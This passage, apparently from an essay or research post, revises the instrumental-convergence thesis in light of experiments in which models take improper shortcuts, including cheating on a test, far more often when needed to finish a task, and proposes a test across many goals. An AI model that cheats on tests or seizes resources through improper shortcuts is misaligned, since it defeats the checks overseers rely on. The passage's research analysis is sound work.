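The growing list of conditions on the thesis is the closest thing to a revision of it. After these experiments, a defender could replace "many intelligent agents will seek resources" with the narrower forecast that models will take an improper shortcut much more often when they need it to finish a task, and hardly ever when it is useless. This forecast rules out more than the old one did, because a high rate of useless shortcuts would contradict it. But it covers any useful means, including cheating on a test,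 and does not predict whether different goals lead to the same means. To restore that part of the thesis, researchers would have to offer the same resource to models with many different goals and compare how often the models took it.
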